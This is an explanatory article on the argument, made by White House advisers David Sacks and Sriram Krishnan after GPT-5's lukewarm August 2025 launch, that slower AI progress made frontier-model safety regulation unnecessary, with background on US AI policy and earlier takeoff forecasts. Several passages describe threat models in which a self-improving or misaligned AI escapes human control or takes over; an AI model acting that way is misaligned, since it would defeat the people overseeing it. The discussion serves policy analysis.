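# The 2025 AI slowdown as an argument against AI safety regulation

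## Background: GPT-5 and US AI policy in August 2025

In the American debate over artificial intelligence (AI), proponents of the slowdown argument held that slower or unremarkable AI progress in 2025 showed that safety regulation of the most capable AI models was unnecessary. They made this argument in August 2025, after OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-5 to a lukewarm reception. Two of them, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, advised the White House on AI, and others invested in technology companies. Their opponents were researchers and campaigners who warn that advanced AI could slip out of human control or help someone kill large numbers of people, and who want laws requiring AI companies to guard against such outcomes.

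### The launch of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, nearly two and a half years after GPT-4 and later than it had planned. According to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the Wall Street Journal reported in December 2024 that the scale of the project was straining OpenAI's supply of computing power. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, offered GPT-4.5 as a stopgap in February 2025, then announced a further delay in April and released o3 in the meantime. o3 was a "reasoning model", one that works through a problem in intermediate steps before it answers, and later models were compared with it. Through o3, ChatGPT's users got some of the improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-5 months before GPT-5 was released.

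Before the launch, Altman had described GPT-5 both as a way to consolidate OpenAI's products and as a major advance. In a roadmap post of 12 February, which the software engineer Willison (2025) copied to his blog, he said GPT-5 would integrate much of OpenAI's existing technology, including o3, and spare users from having to choose between models. That same month, according to Futurism, he said the leap from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would be similar to the leap from GPT-3 to GPT-4. In July, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman says AI might one day solve questions* (2025), he told the podcaster Theo Von that GPT-5 had perfectly answered a question he did not himself understand, and that he had felt "useless relative to the AI". Windows Central reported that he also compared the model's development to the Manhattan Project. On the eve of the launch, he told journalists that using GPT-5 felt like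 talking to an expert with a PhD in any topic. *Will GPT-5 let OpenAI break away from the pack?* (Goldman, 2025) adds that he called it a "significant step" towards AI with the breadth of human abilities.

The released GPT‑5 was closer to the February roadmap. OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), describes a single system in which a fast model answers most questions and a slower reasoning model, "GPT‑5 thinking", handles the hard ones. A router chooses between them based on the type of conversation, the difficulty of the question, the tools needed and any explicit request from the user to think hard. Once users reach their usage limit, smaller "mini" models handle further questions. The design relied heavily on the router, since the same question could get a strong or weak answer depending on where the router sent it.

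GPT-5's router broke on launch day. Altman wrote on 8 August, in a post that Willison reproduced, that it had been "out of commission for a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result, presumably because hard questions were going to the fast model. He promised that GPT-5 would seem smarter from that day on. VentureBeat reported that some of the performance charts in the livestream were also wrong, which Altman attributed to people working late and being very tired.

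Subscribers also complained about usage limits and the loss of older models they liked. According to The Decoder, users on the paid ChatGPT Plus plan could send 100 messages every three hours before a smaller model took over, and could select the thinking model for only 200 messages a week; Altman promised to double Plus users' limits. OpenAI had made GPT-5 the default in place of five older models, including o3 and GPT-4o, and had cut off access to them immediately and without notice. Platformer judged GPT-5 clearly superior to OpenAI's earlier models at coding and creative writing, but described a large user backlash over the removals. Many people had grown attached to GPT-4o's warmer manner. OpenAI restored it for Plus subscribers within a day, and about a week later Altman told reporters that "we totally screwed up some things on the rollout" (Fortune, 2025).

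GPT-5's underlying models were a modest improvement on o3, and the launch problems had no bearing on how capable they were. GPT-5 scored 94.6 percent against o3's 88.9 on a set of competition mathematics problems but did about as well as o3 on a number of coding tests, as *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, from the AI newsletter Transformer, pointed out. A small gain between successive models might be a sign that research is slowing down, whereas a broken router is a product fault that engineers can repair overnight. Someone using ChatGPT on 7 August had no easy way to tell the two apart. An MIT Technology Review article, whose opening appears in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, similarly observes that the bugs and the vanished models overshadowed whatever progress GPT-5 represented.

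Press coverage of GPT-5 was unenthusiastic. In *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (Krietzberg, 2025), one AI researcher said the model was a disappointment only relative to what people had expected. Others went further and said that progress had plateaued. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry's claims, wrote of "a point of diminishing returns".

### Timelines, takeoff and other terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work people can do. Definitions vary, so claims that AGI is near or far depend on which one is used. OpenAI's mission statement, which Goldman quotes, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system could meet that definition without meeting the looser but more demanding one in the MIT Technology Review article, which describes AGI as technology that can do whatever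 humans can do, and better.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Legislators need a more precise definition, so they usually set a threshold of training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train a model.

A timeline is a forecast of when AGI, or some other capability, will arrive. Takeoff is the period that follows, as AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond any human. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, while a slow one lasts years and has visible economic effects along the way.

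People who expect a fast takeoff usually expect it to come from recursive self-improvement. An AI system that is good enough at AI research designs a better successor, which designs a still better one, and so on. Each round could take less time than the one before, but whether it would is disputed. The loop accelerates only if each gain in research ability outweighs the growing difficulty of finding further improvements. Experiments also take computer chips and time, and a more capable researcher does not automatically have more of either.

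The date when AGI arrives doesn't determine how fast the takeoff will be. Suppose researchers don't build AGI until 2055, and the missing piece turns out to be an algorithm that runs on computers already in use. Millions of copies could start working on AI research in the same week, and the takeoff might be over in a few months. Now suppose instead that AGI arrives in 2028, but each copy needs a whole data centre to run and every further improvement has to wait for new chip factories and power stations. The takeoff could then last a decade or more. A disappointing model in 2025 might be decent evidence for the late date in the first scenario, but the takeoff in that scenario would be just as fast.

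Forecasts of this kind are hard to check, so people look for something they can measure now. A common choice is the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. At its launch, GPT-5 had a time horizon of two hours and seventeen minutes on software tasks, which Transformer reported as a record for a language model. That figure is the time a person would need, and GPT-5 may finish much sooner. It fails half the time on tasks of that length.

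### US policy in the months before

The Trump administration had come out against heavy AI regulation six months before GPT-5's release. On 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that he was there to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, which had been the title of the conference a couple of years earlier. He warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" and that restricting AI at that stage would unfairly benefit incumbents, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). His best-known line, quoted at the top of The Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*, was that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety".

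Vance based his case against regulation on AI's promise, saying he had never encountered a breakthrough that so clearly called for less caution. In August his colleagues opposed regulation for nearly the opposite reason, arguing that progress had been less dramatic than people worried about AI had predicted. This shift doesn't make the later argument wrong, but the administration held its view of regulation well before it had the evidence from GPT-5.

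The federal government's most immediate dispute over AI policy was with the states. Congress had passed no law on the safety of frontier models, and state legislatures were writing their own. Republicans therefore put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into that summer's budget reconciliation bill, which the Senate could pass by simple majority. The measure was a top priority for Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Sacks and Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, also supported it. Opponents came from both parties and included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors.

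Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, opposed the moratorium because she feared it would undermine state laws on consumer privacy and children's online safety. According to Inside Privacy, she reached a deal with Senator Ted Cruz to cut the moratorium to five years and exempt certain state laws. The deal collapsed during the Senate's all-night voting session. Blackburn then joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State, in proposing an amendment to strike the moratorium, and the Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 early on 1 July.

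The margin was large, but it is weak evidence of what senators thought about extreme risks from AI. In the Senate Commerce Committee's announcement of the result, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell spoke of robocalls, deepfakes and autonomous vehicles. A senator could vote to protect state laws on those subjects without having a view on frontier models.

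Three weeks later, on 23 July, the White House published its AI Action Plan, a set of policy goals that McDermott Will & Emery's *White House releases “America’s AI Action Plan”* describes as nonbinding. The plan contained no new moratorium and relied on federal funding instead. IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan* quotes the plan's position that federal AI funding should not go to states with "burdensome AI regulations", though Washington should respect states' right to pass "prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation. The effect on states would depend heavily on which laws officials judged burdensome and which prudent. MeriTalk reported that agencies were to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when making grants, and that the Federal Communications Commission was to examine whether state AI rules interfered with its work.

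The plan was friendlier to safety work than Vance's speech had led people to expect. Transformer's *Trump’s surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* lists the parts that pleased safety groups:

- research into interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), control and robustness;
- a continuing role for CAISI, the government's centre for AI standards and testing;
- controls on the export of advanced chips;
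- a requirement that federally funded institutions screen orders for synthetic DNA, as a defence against engineered pathogens.

However, companies still had no obligation to evaluate their models. The plan avoided the subject of AGI, and Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, called the plan a "missed opportunity" to address loss of control.

Two state bills on frontier models were pending in August. California's SB 53 was still before the legislature, while New York's RAISE Act had passed and awaited the governor's decision. Both dealt with catastrophic risk, meaning mass death or damage on a scale specified in the bills. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had signalled that he would resist if the federal government withheld funds over his state's AI rules.

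The officials who soon made the slowdown argument had helped set this federal policy. Sacks, a venture capitalist and co-host of the technology podcast *All-In*, was President Trump's AI and crypto "czar". The signature block in Chiang's online copy of the Action Plan lists him as Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, alongside Kratsios and Marco Rubio. Krishnan, a technology investor, was the White House's senior policy advisor for AI. Goldman (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda hands Silicon Valley the win*, counted both among the "accelerationists", who want AI developed and deployed as fast as possible and regard most regulation as an obstacle.

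According to Goldman, the accelerationists had pushed aside two older camps that often disagreed with each other. One worked on fairness and accountability in AI systems already in use. The other warned of existential risk. Opponents often call its members "doomers", a label for anyone who thinks advanced AI could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Goldman doubted that philosophical arguments would bring either camp back, and thought it more likely that something would have to go wrong first and the public would have to push back. GPT-5 came out two weeks after her article, and Sacks announced later that month that "the Doomer narratives were wrong".

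## What officials and industry voices argued after GPT-5

Sacks made his announcement in a post on X on Saturday 9 August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5. The post was about 600 words long, according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*. Journalists soon quoted it as a sign of how the White House now saw AI, but Sacks wrote little in it about a slowdown and made no explicit demand about regulation. He connected the slowdown to regulation later that month on his podcast.

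### Sacks's post of 9 August

The full text is in *David Sacks is correct*, a Marginal Revolution blog post by the economist Tyler Cowen. Sacks began with the "Doomer narratives", which he said assumed a "rapid take-off" to AGI, in which the leading AI model would use its intelligence to improve itself, leave the others far behind and quickly become a "godlike superintelligence". He said the opposite was happening.

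His first piece of evidence was that the leading models were "clustering around similar performance benchmarks", meaning that they had similar scores on standard sets of test problems. He added that companies kept leapfrogging each other with new versions, which "shouldn't be possible if one achieves rapid take-off". On this reasoning, a model able to improve itself would widen its lead every month, and rivals would never catch up. Rivals were catching up, so no company had such a model. This is a fair inference about the models on sale in August 2025, but it is much weaker as a forecast, because the companies could be just as close together in the years before one of them managed to set off self-improvement.

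Sacks also thought that models were becoming specialised "in personality, modes, coding and math", whereas his opponents had expected one model to become all-knowing. This specialisation is weaker evidence than the leapfrogging. A chatbot's personality is a product decision, as when OpenAI took away GPT-4o's warmer manner, and tells us little about what the underlying model can do. A company that leads in coding might also lead in the skill that matters most for self-improvement, since AI research involves a lot of programming.

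He acknowledged that AI was progressing and praised "strong improvement in quality, usability, and price/performance" across the top companies. He called this great engineering worth celebrating, but "not the stuff of apocalyptic pronouncements". "Oppenheimer has left the building," he added, presumably referring to people like Altman, who had compared GPT-5's development to the Manhattan Project weeks earlier.

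The rest of the post describes what Sacks called a "Goldilocks" situation. Five major American companies were competing vigorously on frontier models, which he thought brought out the best in all of them and helped America win the AI race. He didn't name the five. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*, found it unclear which ones he meant and listed eight candidates: Meta, Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Apple, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. (Sacks's venture firm had moved to sell its stakes in Meta and xAI when he began advising the White House.)

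Sacks quoted Balaji Srinivasan, a technology investor, on what this competition meant. Srinivasan had written that many models had converged on similar capabilities. He therefore expected power to be spread among "various human/AI fusions", with no single AGI in a dominant position. He mocked the alternative of an AGI that turns everyone into paperclips, a reference to a thought experiment in which a machine told to make paperclips converts everything within reach into them. Srinivasan's conclusion goes well beyond the benchmark scores. A balance of power among "human/AI fusions" is reassuring only if the humans are in charge of them, and Srinivasan and the people he mocked disagree about whether people will stay in charge of very capable AI systems.

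Sacks thought the most likely dystopia was instead a combination of corporate and state power like the one he saw in the Twitter Files, internal documents about content moderation that Elon Musk released after buying Twitter. He feared that the government could use "Trust & Safety" teams for censorship, and thought several strong private companies would make that harder. This was the closest he came to discussing regulation in the post. He was objecting to government control of what AI systems may say, which is rather different from a law requiring companies to test whether their models could help with biological weapons.

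He also expected open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt, to play a major role because they offered "80-90% of the capability at 10-20% of the cost". He gave no source for the figures, and a percentage of capability has no agreed meaning. A cheaper model might match the best one on everyday questions but fail on the hardest. He said China had "gone all-in" on open source, and he wanted more American companies to release open-source models, as OpenAI and Meta had.

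Sacks then described two divisions of labour. The first was between general-purpose models and the many specialised applications that startups would build on them, so that no single superintelligence captured all the value. The second was between people and AI. Models were "still at zero in terms of setting their own objective function", meaning that a person has to give them their goal. People also had to supply context, write detailed prompts, check the output and repeat. Srinivasan described this as AI working "middle-to-middle", not end-to-end. This describes how most businesses used AI in 2025 well, but as a reply to fears about losing control, it misses the point of the paperclip story, in which a person sets the machine's goal and the trouble comes from how the machine pursues it.

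Sacks concluded from the need for human supervision that "apocalyptic predictions of job loss are as overhyped as AGI itself". Lichtenberg offered some evidence against him: a survey by the employment consultants Challenger, Gray & Christmas showed layoffs up 140 percent in July 2025, with nearly half connected to AI and "technological updates". But the figure covered only one month, and "technological updates" include much besides AI. Neither man had much evidence. In any case, many people could lose their jobs without a takeoff, to models that never improve themselves.

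Sacks wrote, "The AI race is highly dynamic so this could change," and near the end he allowed that the market might shrink to a few companies once the investment boom was over. He summed up by saying that "the latest releases" showed AI capabilities to be more decentralised than many had predicted. He never mentioned GPT-5, but readers made the connection from the timing, and they were probably right to. However, nearly everything in the post would also fit very fast progress, such as five companies all doubling their models' abilities every few months and staying level with one another.

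Cowen's endorsement supports this reading. He was "quite pleased with GPT-5", so he did not agree with Sacks out of disappointment. He thought the model was evidence against the more extreme scenarios for AI, "whether destructive or utopian".

### From the forecast to the laws

Sacks drew a conclusion about policy around two weeks later, in the All-In episode *AI Bubble Pops, Zuck Freezes Hiring, Newsom’s 2028 Surge, Russia/Ukraine Endgame*. AI stocks had dropped that week, by about 10 percent on his estimate, after a widely shared MIT study found that 95 percent of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. Sacks thought that the boom would continue and that the new scepticism was healthy, and he explained why with a short history of the previous three years.

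Sacks said that after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, the dominant story was that AGI was two to three years away. In his account, that story encouraged utopian hopes but also fears of mass unemployment and a rapid takeoff, and those fears led to a political backlash, with a thousand AI bills going through state legislatures. His example was SB 1047, a California bill on frontier model safety that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Sacks said all of this was based on "fantastical" ideas about what AI would do in the next two or three years, and that the recent scepticism was a rebuttal to them.

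This time Sacks named GPT-5. Many people had expected a huge breakthrough, and Altman had teased the launch with a picture of the Death Star, but the reviews were mixed. Sacks again granted that the model was progress and said it had only fallen short of expectations. He said people could now see that AI was not in a loop of recursive self-improvement. He called it "a more normal technology race", so "a more normal logic" could apply in both investment and policy.

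Sacks did not say what normal logic would require. Aircraft, cars and medicines are all normal technologies, and governments impose safety rules on all of them, often before a company may sell its product. Someone could accept everything Sacks said about GPT-5 and still conclude that AI companies should be inspected as drug makers are. He evidently meant something lighter, but the word "normal" doesn't imply that.

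Sacks's history of the backlash is only partly right. A thousand state bills are unlikely to have all come from a belief in rapid takeoff, and when the Senate voted in July to protect state AI laws, Cantwell talked about robocalls and deepfakes, which already exist. Sacks has a better case on frontier safety bills like SB 1047, because their supporters did benefit from a sense that AI was moving fast. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, which disputes the slowdown, largely attributes the prominence of AI safety in 2023 to the perception that AI was further along than most people had realised. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* similarly argues that the debate over regulation would have been vastly different without the impressive releases of GPT-4, o1 and o3. If exciting models helped create the demand for laws, a dull one would weaken it.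 That explains why politicians' interest rises and falls, but whether the laws are a good idea depends on what AI systems can do and are likely to do next, which politicians can overestimate or underestimate.

Transformer worried that people like Sacks would come away with "a false sense of security". There is some evidence that the mood in Washington had changed. Dave Kasten, who advises people there on AI policy, said in a remark quoted in thezvi's *GPT-5* that many of them, including people who barely used AI, had asked him what would happen now that GPT-5 was a failure. *Is AI hitting a wall?*, a Financial Times article by Heikkilä, Bradshaw and colleagues (2025), reported that suspicions of a slowdown were already starting to influence US trade and technology policy. It quoted Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, who thought the administration's push to get other countries to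 adopt American AI was probably due to "a different belief in the likelihood of a hard AGI take-off scenario".

The newsletter writer thezvi objected that the administration had settled on these priorities months before the launch, so GPT-5 could hardly have caused them. The dates support his objection, at least for the broad direction of policy. McBride's explanation could still be right, since officials may have doubted a fast takeoff all along and seen GPT-5 as a convenient opportunity to say so.

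Not everyone close to the administration accepted that AI was slowing down. Dean Ball, who had just left the White House, wrote that frontier models had improved more between April 2024 and April 2025 than between GPT-3 and GPT-4. He said that people who took GPT-5 as evidence of a slowdown were "fooling themselves".

### Krishnan on imminent AGI

Sriram Krishnan wrote on X that the "notion of imminent AGI" had been "a distraction and harmful" and was "now effectively proven wrong". He posted this no later than 9 September 2025, the date of *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress*, a reply on the discussion forum LessWrong. Obsolete quotes it next to Sacks's post, but the two posts made different arguments. Krishnan's was about when AGI would arrive, while Sacks's was about whether one company would pull far ahead of the others and called AGI overhyped only in passing.

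How much Krishnan was claiming depends on what he meant by "imminent". If he meant within the next few months, GPT-5 was good evidence for his view, because it was the flagship product of the company most eager to build AGI and nobody thought it was AGI. If he meant within five years, the events of August 2025 could have made AGI by then less likely but could not have ruled it out. The difference matters for policy, because a legislature might reasonably ignore something that is ruled out for the rest of the year but ought to think hard about something that might arrive before 2030. Krishnan said he would write about the subject separately. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of a forecast in which AGI arrives within a few years, called Krishnan's and Sacks's posts "deranged and/or dishonest".

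### What companies and investors said

In the same weeks, many people in the technology industry stopped talking about AGI. *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) collected examples. Altman, who had written in January that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, now called it "not a super-useful term". Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted in April that AGI would arrive within three to five years, but was now urging Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, called AGI overhyped.

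Most of these people drew lessons for business. Shay Boloor, a market strategist, found the change "very healthy" because markets reward execution. Christopher Symons, the chief AI scientist at a digital health company, complained that talk of AGI drew resources away from more useful applications. On *All-In*, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya worried that successive models weren't getting meaningfully better even on the big benchmarks, which companies tend to over-optimise for. He also asked whether AI companies had put too much money into one technical approach, but he didn't discuss the state bills, as Sacks did.

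Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, suspected that Altman had dropped the term to avoid regulation while OpenAI went on building more powerful models. He told Goldman that Altman was like a cocaine salesman who says it's unclear whether cocaine is really a drug. Tegmark was guessing at Altman's motive, and a more innocent explanation is that Altman had oversold GPT-5 and wanted to lower expectations. Altman had not become pessimistic about the technology, either. According to Heikkilä and colleagues, he told reporters that chatbots were "not going to get much better" but that the underlying models were "still getting better at a rapid rate".

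When companies lobbied against particular laws that month, they used other arguments. OpenAI wrote to Governor Newsom suggesting that California treat the company as complying with state law because it had signed the European Union's code of practice on AI, among other agreements. That argument was about duplicated rules and didn't depend on how good GPT-5 was. The Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, urged Newsom to oppose five AI bills, including SB 53. Transformer reported both efforts in the same issue as its warning about GPT-5 and didn't link either to a slowdown. Sacks, who was an investor as well as an official, drew the clearest regulatory conclusion from slower progress.

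### Scaling sceptics who want regulation

Gary Marcus, the critic who had written of diminishing returns, made a more technical claim about how the models were developed. For years, AI companies had improved their models mainly by scaling, which meant making them larger and training them on more text with more computing power. Newport explains in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* that this training, called pretraining, produced the large gains of GPT-3 and GPT-4 and then became less effective. Companies turned to post-training, which refines a pretrained model for particular kinds of task. Newport compares pretraining to building a car and post-training to souping it up.

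Marcus took GPT-5 as confirmation of his earlier views. In *GPT-5 hot take*, his first reaction to the launch, he wrote that AGI in 2027 seemed "more and more remote by the day". He made the case at greater length in a New York Times essay on 3 September, *The Fever Dream of Imminent ‘Superintelligence’ Is Finally Breaking* (Marcus, 2025), where he wrote that GPT-5 "shows decisively that scaling has lost steam".

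Sacks, Krishnan and Marcus could each be right while the others are wrong. If five companies stay level with one another and all build AGI in 2027, Sacks would be right that no company pulled far ahead, but Krishnan would be wrong about AGI. If scaling has stopped producing gains but a researcher finds a better method next year, Marcus would be right about scaling, but AGI might still come soon. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief scientist, took a position similar to this second case. He told the Financial Times that language models trained purely on text were reaching diminishing returns, but that AI systems trained to understand the real world through video were "definitely not hitting a ceiling".

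Marcus also disagreed with Sacks about policy. He wrote that many things, "from regulation to research strategy", needed rethinking, and he had supported SB 1047, the bill that Sacks cited as a product of fantasy. He estimates that AGI is roughly eight to fifteen years away, which is long by Silicon Valley's standards but leaves little time to prepare for a machine that can do most human work.

The fairness and accountability camp, often labelled "AI ethics", takes a similar position. According to Obsolete, its members tend to think people have overstated the speed of AI progress, and often dismiss AGI as science fiction or a scam. They favour regulation because of the harm they think AI does now. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that the promise of imminent AGI is "tilting the scales" in debates about how AI affects society. On this view, Krishnan is right that talk of imminent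 AGI is a distraction, and it distracts people from the need to hold AI companies to account today.

Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI* argues that Congress should treat AI hype like any other claim that can move markets. Before GPT-5, its writer had never expected to argue for more regulation. The article also argues that a company that can't launch a product without chaos shouldn't be trusted with AGI, if it ever builds it. A bad launch is weak evidence about how a company would handle a dangerous system. Still, the writer shared Sacks's disappointment and came to favor more regulation, so that disappointment alone can't settle whether AI should be regulated.

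### The argument step by step

The crude version of the slowdown argument, that GPT-5 was a letdown and so AI needs no safety rules, is plainly invalid. A better version keeps Sacks's hedges, applies only to special rules for frontier models, and concludes only that governments should hold off for now:

1. The demand for these rules rests on a prediction that AGI is a few years away and that a rapid takeoff will follow. *(Stated by Sacks on All-In.)*
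2. If the prediction were right, the leading model would be pulling away from its rivals, and major releases would bring large jumps in ability. *(Sacks stated the part about rivals. The part about jumps is implicit in his remarks on GPT-5.)*
3. In fact the leading models are close together, their makers keep overtaking one another, and GPT-5 was an incremental improvement. *(Stated by Sacks.)*
4. So the prediction is wrong, at least for the next several years. *(Stated by Sacks about takeoff and by Krishnan about AGI, though neither gave a number of years.)*
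5. If the situation changes, governments will notice in time to pass laws before a catastrophe. *(Must be supplied.)*
6. Frontier models pose no other danger that would justify the rules today, or existing law already deals with it. *(Must be supplied.)*
7. The rules would be costly now, because they would slow American companies down and favour incumbents. *(Stated by Vance in February. Sacks's talk of winning the AI race points the same way.)*
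8. Therefore governments should not impose special safety rules on frontier models for now. *(Sacks got as far as "a more normal logic".)*

Marcus could accept nearly all of these claims about GPT-5 and still reject the conclusion, because his case for regulation never depended on a takeoff. To answer him, someone who cites the slowdown as a reason not to regulate has to show that today's models, and the somewhat better ones that would follow even in a slowdown, are safe enough without new rules. Similar benchmark scores across companies wouldn't be enough to show this, since their models might all be dangerous in the same way.

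The argument needs the assumption about timely warning because Sacks himself said the situation "could change". Waiting is therefore sensible only if the change would be visible and slow enough for lawmakers to respond. A slow takeoff might well give them that time, but a fast one probably wouldn't, given that Congress had still passed no law on the safety of frontier models nearly three years after the launch of ChatGPT.

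## What AI safety advocates had predicted

In the post that Marginal Revolution reproduced, Sacks gave no name or date for the prediction he declared wrong. Axios interpreted his post to mean that the fear of one model dominating all the others now looked far-fetched. Whether anything in August 2025 could refute that fear depends on when its proponents expected the leader to break away. Their best-known writings mostly tie that moment to the automation of AI research, and the two recent ones that give a date put it in 2027 or later.

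### The takeoff debate before 2024

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the fear its standard form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He said that a project has a "decisive strategic advantage" when its lead in technology and other resources is large enough for it to dominate the world. To think about how quickly AI might give someone such a lead, he wrote the speed of a system's improvement as a fraction:

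rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. As long as people supply the effort, optimisation power grows only as fast as companies can hire researchers and buy computers. Past a point that Bostrom called the crossover, the system supplies most of the effort itself, so every improvement also raises optimisation power. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, it cancels out the gain in optimisation power, and intelligence grows at a steady rate.

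The formula doesn't imply a single winner, so Bostrom also compared the length of the takeoff with the gap between competitors, which he expected to be a few months to a few years. Suppose two companies are six months apart. If the takeoff lasts a week, the leader finishes before its rival starts, but if it lasts thirty years, both are going through it for most of that time. Bostrom thought a takeoff lasting decades was less likely than a faster one, so he took the possibility of a single winner seriously. He didn't think the takeoff was close, though. The surveys of AI researchers in his book gave a 10 percent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2022, 50 percent by 2040 and 90 percent by 2075, and he thought the researchers had put too little weight on late dates.

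Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), came closer to the view that Sacks attacked. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he predicted that one AI project would overtake the rest of the world within weeks or hours. His 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* supported this with an argument from evolution. Human brains are roughly four times the size of chimpanzees', and ordinary natural selection took only a few million years to turn an ape into a species that does science. Yudkowsky inferred that the returns to extra intelligence don't fall off steeply, so an AI that could redesign itself would gain a lot by doing so. Hanson replied that useful innovations come in many small pieces from all over an economy, and that firms copy or trade them, which makes it hard for one small team to outgrow everyone else. In 2025, techniques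 spread between AI companies within months, which looked more like Hanson's picture.

Yudkowsky had also once given dates. Around 2001 his institute, then under an earlier name, guessed that its own AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. This prediction of an early takeoff by a single project was wrong, and it was more than twenty years old when GPT-5 came out. By 2017 Yudkowsky was arguing nearly the reverse, that even leading researchers might fail to see AGI coming two years ahead.

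Paul Christiano, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, made the best-known case against a fast takeoff in *Takeoff speeds*, a February 2018 essay. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even this slow takeoff would require growth of about 19 percent a year, several times faster than the world economy has ever grown. His main argument was that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at improving AI, someone will build one that is slightly worse at it, and companies will already be making money from that one. He expected the changes to start sooner than in a fast takeoff and to involve many competitors. Christiano still thought that AI might take control from people, and he spent his career trying to prevent it. He had forecast roughly the competition among several companies that Sacks described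 as bad news for the "Doomers."

Experts on AI safety still disagreed about takeoff when the state bills were being written. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), McLean interviewed 17 of them between March 2023 and February 2024. Four thought a "hard takeoff", within months, days or even hours, was likely, and one thought it unlikely; not everyone discussed the question. David Krueger thought it highly plausible that the dangerous part would take less than a month, while Ajeya Cotra expected several months to a couple of years. Seven accepted to some degree the story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two rejected it. Others worried more about extreme inequality or institutions collapsing. McLean warned readers not to treat the sample as representative. It probably understates support for the fastest scenarios, because nobody from MIRI was available.

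### Shorter timelines and named years

After ChatGPT's release, some people who worried about AI began to predict the year AGI would arrive. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". He extrapolated from training compute and algorithmic efficiency, which he estimated were each growing about threefold a year, or about tenfold combined. Companies were also finding ways to make models more useful, such as giving them tools and time to reason. He argued that these gains had taken models from the level of a preschooler to the level of a smart high-school student in four years, and that another jump of the same size would produce a model able to do an AI researcher's job. Millions of copies of that model might then make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year.

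This is a clear prediction of takeoff through self-improvement, but its deadline was later than 2025. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, still rated AGI by 2027 as "open" in mid-2026, because nobody had shown a model doing research from start to finish without help. It rated the intelligence explosion of 2027–29 as "pending". It also marked as wrong Aschenbrenner's prediction that open-source models would fade and American companies would build a durable lead on secret algorithms. Two years later, Chinese open models were about three to six months behind the best proprietary ones and cost far less. Sacks, who had predicted a major role for open source, judged that point better than Aschenbrenner.

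Dario Amodei is harder to classify because he runs Anthropic, which builds frontier models, and also warns about their dangers. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he wrote that "powerful AI", his preferred term for something like AGI, could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer. That prediction is nearly impossible to refute because it gives only an earliest possible date. In March 2025 he was more specific, telling an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year.

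Amodei's window of three to six months ended in September 2025. If he meant code in general, which is the natural reading, the forecast failed badly. He said that October that it had come true inside Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with, a much narrower claim that outsiders had no good way to check. He probably erred in part by underestimating how long companies take to change how they work, even when a tool is good enough. The failure is weak evidence about whether AI will one day automate research, but it gave anyone who heard the forecast good reason to trust his other dates less.

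Elon Musk, who signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development and later supported SB 1047, made an even bolder prediction. In April 2024 he said that AI would probably be smarter than the smartest human the next year or within two years. Sacks said on the podcast that after ChatGPT, people expected AGI in two to three years, which describes Musk's view well but Bostrom's and Christiano's poorly.

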